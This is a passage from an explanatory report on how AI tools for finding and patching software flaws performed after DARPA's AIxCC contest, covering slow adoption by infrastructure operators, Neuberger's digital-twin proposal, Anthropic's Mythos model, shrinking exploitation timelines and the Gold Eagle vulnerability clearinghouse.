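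The two top-placed systems did better than these agents. Of the patches counted, 84% of Team Atlanta's and 79% of Trail of Bits' were correct. Kim and colleagues give a lower figure for Team Atlanta, 31 correct patches out of 42 submitted, or 74%. Zhang and colleagues counted only 37 of those submissions, apparently because they left out duplicates. All 11 of Shellphish's patches were correct. Its system fuzzed each patched program for five minutes before submitting the patch, but submitting so few may also have helped it avoid mistakes.

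The best patches were as good as a maintainer's. Team Atlanta's system patched a real flaw in PDFBox with a fix identical to the one the project adopted.

These results partly support the claim that AI can write sound patches. By mid-2025 it often could, but even the two leading systems got roughly one patch in five or six wrong, too many for a maintainer to accept their patches without review. A maintainer would also find the mistakes harder to spot than the organizers did, because the organizers could test each patch against proofs from seven teams and then review it by hand. These error rates apply to the models of that period, and Zhang and colleagues note striking progress since early 2026 in both finding and repairing flaws.

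The contest did not test the rest of Neuberger's argument, that patches reach the systems people rely on and that defenders gain more than attackers. Nobody had to install a patch for a planted flaw, and no attackers took part. To encourage adoption, DARPA and ARPA-H offered the teams another $1.4 million to integrate their technology into critical infrastructure software, and DARPA has since confirmed that all seven systems are available as open source. But the teams had built them for large cloud clusters, at a cost of hundreds of dollars per challenge. Zhang and colleagues point out that individual developers and small teams need something cheap that runs on one machine.

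## Real software, slow adoption and faster attackers, August 2025 to December 2026

After the final, DARPA paid the seven finalists to use their systems on software that people rely on. It offered $1.4 million in total, and each team could earn up to $200,000, with a limit of $10,000 per project. DARPA also tracked how the teams dealt with maintainers. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the teams had a total of 83 vulnerabilities to their credit when the program ended in March 2026, spread over more than 30 projects, some of them commercial and others open-source. The projects included Linux, Android, SQLite and Redis, a widely used data-storage tool. The government awarded $830,000 of the $1.4 million.

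In the final, the systems had found 18 real flaws by DARPA's count and 25 by Zhang and colleagues' later count, but they had six days rather than months. Cybersecurity Dive does not report how many of the 83 flaws the maintainers have fixed, or why $570,000 went unclaimed.

The teams had to change their systems for this work. A scoring program read the output in the contest, but maintainers need reports they can follow. The contest also counted only flaws that crashed a program. The teams say that outside the contest, AI has been particularly useful for "logic bugs", where the code runs but does the wrong thing, such as showing one customer another customer's records. Fuzzing tends to miss these bugs because nothing crashes, so LLMs probably add most to the older tools here.

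The teams kept working after the prize money stopped. Andrew Carney of DARPA said Team Atlanta had found flaws in several core Apache libraries and in U-Boot, a program that starts up many small devices. Another team, 42-b3yond-6ug, found flaws in the Linux kernel that could have let attackers disable devices common in critical infrastructure.

### Slow uptake by infrastructure operators

DARPA has had much less success with the companies that run power, water and hospitals. It briefed several sector coordinating councils, through which each industry works with the government on security, and introduced the teams to operators and their suppliers. Tyler Nighswander, a researcher at Theori, told Cybersecurity Dive that the introductions had "varying degrees of success". Theori had signed agreements with "fewer than five" critical infrastructure organizations.

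Nighswander said some companies have not adopted the systems because they do not understand how the systems would work on their equipment, or because they think their own security staff are enough. Others are interested but cannot get permission, and Nighswander called this red tape the biggest limitation so far.

Theori sells its system, Xint, to businesses, so it has good reason to report a high number. That makes the low number more believable, but the explanation is also a little convenient for Theori. Some of the companies that said no may have doubted the product. In the final, the organizers had rejected about two-thirds of Theori's patches.

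The biggest success so far in critical infrastructure is a partnership between Trail of Bits and the Department of Health and Human Services to find flaws in medical devices. Michael Brown of Trail of Bits said it had fixed many vulnerabilities, working with healthcare providers and their suppliers, but gave no number. The team had to build an entirely new system instead of using the one tested in the contest, because medical device software usually comes as binary code, the machine instructions produced by compiling source code, which is much harder for LLMs to analyze.

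Carney expects the teams' open-source work to help even companies that never speak to them, because those companies' suppliers build the same free packages into equipment. This is plausible, but operators still have to install the suppliers' updates. The think tank IAPS's 2026 report, *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, cites a survey of 150 respondents by TXOne Networks, which sells security products for industrial systems. Only 15% of organizations applied patches monthly or more often. Almost half of the respondents cited a lack of staff or expertise, and almost half cited the risk of downtime, problems that a better tool for finding flaws does not ease.

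### Neuberger's proposal for digital twins

Since leaving office in January 2025, Neuberger has focused on this part of the problem. In June 2025 she said she had no confidence that any part of US infrastructure was safe from being brought down by a cyberattack, according to Nextgov's *‘I do not have confidence’ that US infrastructure is cyber-secure*. She blamed old technology, equipment not designed to connect to the internet, and weaker security for industrial systems than for office computers.

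Neuberger made her case most fully in *China Is Winning the Cyberwar*, an essay in the September/October 2025 issue of Foreign Affairs. She argued that China had placed malicious software in US energy, water, pipeline and transport systems so it could disrupt them in a crisis, such as one over Taiwan. She wrote that the United States could not credibly threaten to retaliate because its presidents could not be confident that its own defenses would survive the exchange. She therefore treated finding and fixing flaws as part of deterrence, alongside offensive capabilities and clearer warnings to Beijing.

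For the defensive part, Neuberger proposed digital twins. A digital twin is a software replica of a physical object or system, such as a turbine or a power grid, that uses sensor data to behave as the original does. She wanted a national effort to build them for several hundred of the most sensitive infrastructure systems, with the owners' consent. AI would make it practical to model systems of that size.

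Suppose a water utility knows of 200 flaws in its equipment and can deal with only 20 this year. Severity ratings are of limited help, because a serious flaw in the billing system may matter less than a minor one in the controller that sets the chlorine dose. The security team couldn't responsibly test attacks on a working plant, but with a digital twin it could simulate an attack through each flaw, see what happened to the water, and deal first with the flaws that led to the most damage.

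The ranking is useful even if the utility cannot install a patch, because the team knows which machines to isolate, replace or watch most closely. According to the essay, the replica also shows what normal operation looks like, so an odd valve movement in the real plant would stand out. A team could presumably also try a patch on the replica first. Carney told Cybersecurity Dive that infrastructure organizations often struggle to test patches on their customized equipment and are especially interested in help with this.

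AIxCC systems read source code to find flaws. The digital twins Neuberger proposes are meant to show whether a flaw matters in a particular plant, and they can also cover weaknesses outside the code, such as a poorly divided network or an account that needs only a password. Her main example in the essay, the Chinese intrusion into US telephone companies known as Salt Typhoon, relied partly on stolen passwords, which no patch would have made useless.

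There is less evidence for using digital twins in cyber defense, though. Rolls-Royce, Ford and BMW use them for engine safety and manufacturing. The closest precedent in the essay is a NATO exercise in which teams attacked and defended replicas of Singaporean infrastructure. Neuberger acknowledged that the models would need data that infrastructure owners may consider proprietary, and that partnerships with those owners would take time. She did not mention that an accurate model of the grid's weak points would be valuable to attackers, who might try to steal it.

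Neuberger suggested that the Department of Energy start with the grid, for which it already has models. Two months earlier, the Trump administration had removed the requirement for the department's AI pilot.

Neuberger has continued to support the idea. In a 2026 interview, summarized in the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *What Winning the AI Race Really Means*, she listed "digital replicas" of energy and water systems among her three priorities, as a way to test defenses continuously. She has also set a recovery target, which is more modest than keeping attackers out and easier to measure. In the a16z podcast *Cyber Resilience in an AI World*, she said a critical power, water or pipeline company should be able to restore service within four to six hours of a disruption.

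Neuberger is now a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), the investment firm that produces the podcast. She had advised the firm part-time since summer 2025 and joined full-time as head of global affairs in June 2026, according to Axios' *Anne Neuberger joins a16z to lead global affairs* (2026). The other guest on the podcast runs a security company that a16z has invested in. Neuberger therefore has a commercial interest in AI defense that she did not have in 2023, although she held much the same views then.

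### Who gains more from AI

In 2023 Neuberger assumed, without saying so, that AI helps defenders more than attackers, but she has since defended that premise openly. At the Munich Security Conference in early 2025, she argued that because attacking is so much easier than defending, AI could make a bigger difference to defenders "if we move out quickly" (The Record's *Anne Neuberger on AI*). On the a16z podcast, she explained that defenders have more to gain from automation because they still do much of their work by hand, such as combining data from many systems to spot something abnormal.

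The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) starts from much the same facts and concludes that AI will probably favor attackers in the near term. Attackers can do their work in fewer steps and less time, while defenders have to check alerts, coordinate several teams and maintain complicated systems, which is harder to speed up. In the long term, according to the report, defenders may gain the advantage because only they can see the whole of their own systems.

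The two positions differ less than they seem to. Neuberger shows how much defenders could gain if they move quickly. The Academies doubt that they will, and the slow uptake among infrastructure operators supports that doubt.

Software companies have moved faster. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model for security work, and said the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One vulnerability in OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic did not release the model publicly. Its Project Glasswing program gave access to around 50 organizations, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, so they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar.

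Record numbers of patches followed. Microsoft fixed 570 vulnerabilities in July 2026, some 620 in August and about 972 in September. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, attributed the rise to AI and called it "a good example of AI helping the defenders more than the attackers". Schneier (2026) expects the numbers to keep rising as the models improve, then fall as the models run out of flaws to find, though he does not say when. If they do fall for that reason, defenders would have a lasting gain, because attackers would have fewer flaws to exploit.

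This is the best evidence so far for Neuberger's premise, but it comes from one of the richest software companies in the world, which can push updates to its users. Volunteer maintainers have far less help. IAPS notes that most of Glasswing's launch partners were large technology firms, and that Anthropic committed $100 million in usage credits to participants and $4 million in donations to open-source security organizations. As of April 2026, the program also appeared to leave out the main manufacturers of industrial control equipment.

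Schneier and David Lie pointed out in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that Anthropic had not published the model's false alarm rate. They expected the model to do worst on software unlike its training data, such as the software in industrial controls and medical devices, unless the user supplied the missing expertise.

### Fixing lags behind finding

When Anthropic announced Mythos, over 99% of the vulnerabilities it had found were still unpatched. David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that companies already had a pile of known flaws "that we just don't fix" (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic caused panic that Mythos will expose cybersecurity weak spots*). The 99% figure partly reflects timing, since Anthropic had only just found many of these flaws and maintainers need time to repair them, but timing is a weaker explanation for the older flaws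 Lindner described.

In October 2026 Anthropic tried to shorten the first part of the delay. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that the company had begun sending its models' bug reports, without human review, to open-source projects that opt in. Maintainers hear of flaws sooner but have to separate the real ones from the false alarms themselves. A separate program with 11 firms brought Claude to defenders of industrial systems, which partly fills the gap IAPS had identified.

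Users also have less time to install a patch once it is out. Schneier warned that AI is good at working out from a patch how to exploit the flaw it fixes, so users now need to install patches "immediately".

IAPS cites data showing that the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours by April 2026. These figures cover only flaws that attackers exploited, and they may exaggerate the fall, because a flaw disclosed in 2026 that nobody exploits until 2028 is not yet in the data. Even if the true figure were several weeks, an operator that patches once a quarter would usually be too late.

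Government warnings have become more urgent. In June 2026 the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand said in a joint statement that AI was rapidly changing cyber risk and that "the timeline is not years, it is months" (Yildirim (2026), in *Top Intel Agencies Say AI-Driven Cyber Catastrophes Are Imminent*). They said AI was making threats faster, larger and more sophisticated, and warned organizations that "breaches will occur". Three months later, security experts cited by Johnson (2026), in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, argued that established security controls could largely manage the threat from AI agents.

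That is encouraging for organizations that can apply those controls, but many of the operators Neuberger worries about cannot. Sam Jones, the other guest on the a16z podcast, said a water treatment plant might depend on a single IT person. If the experts are right, many organizations would probably gain more from applying ordinary controls than from the discovery of new flaws, AIxCC's central task.

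### The dispute over open release

DARPA chose to let anyone, including attackers, download the seven AIxCC systems, while Anthropic limited Mythos to selected organizations. Nick Reese, a former director of emerging technology policy at the Department of Homeland Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that such tools create "a potential advantage for attackers if they get access to the same data". He did not cite a case of attackers using a finalist's system.

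Carney was optimistic in the same article, but mostly about progress. He said DARPA had never expected a technical miracle that was also affordable, and that he was "extraordinarily excited" by the technology's performance and impact. He had answered the worry in 2024, arguing that attackers already had more flaws than they used. The events of 2026 have weakened that argument, because attackers who can turn a newly disclosed flaw into a working attack within hours can use more of the flaws they have.

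A better defense of open release is that withholding the tools would not achieve much. Schneier and Lie reported that the security company Aisle had reproduced many of Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models that were already public. Without the AIxCC systems, attackers would still have more alternatives than a volunteer maintainer with no budget. Trail of Bits says the finalists' tools cost far less to run than those of the big AI companies. The low cost also helps attackers, who do not have to wait for anyone's permission to start.

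### The vulnerability clearinghouse

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order titled Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security. The law firm A&O Shearman says the order gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with the AI industry and infrastructure operators, who take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse must coordinate the search for flaws so that participants do not duplicate or disrupt one another's work, confirm that reported flaws are real, and set priorities for repairing them and distributing patches. The order also told CISA to make it easier for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get AI security tools, according to another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

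On paper, this comes closer than anything in the 2023 plan to covering the steps needed to get a patch into a working power station. The White House launched the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on July 14, about two weeks late. It brought together the White House, CISA, the Treasury and the Defense Department with unnamed infrastructure providers and open-source organizations.

SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) points out that Gold Eagle mainly coordinates and does not direct companies to fix flaws. At the launch, the administration had not said which agency would run it from day to day, how it would protect sensitive data, or how it would fit with CISA's existing programs. Data protection is a serious concern because a central list of confirmed but unpatched flaws would be an obvious target.

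Hsiao (2026) reports in *White House bets on AI clearinghouse to close gap* that analysts immediately asked whether the program could get flaws fixed as well as found. Five weeks after the launch, the debate was still about what Gold Eagle might achieve. Geller (2026) reports in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts called the government's promises overblown but said the program could help organizations decide which flaws to deal with first.
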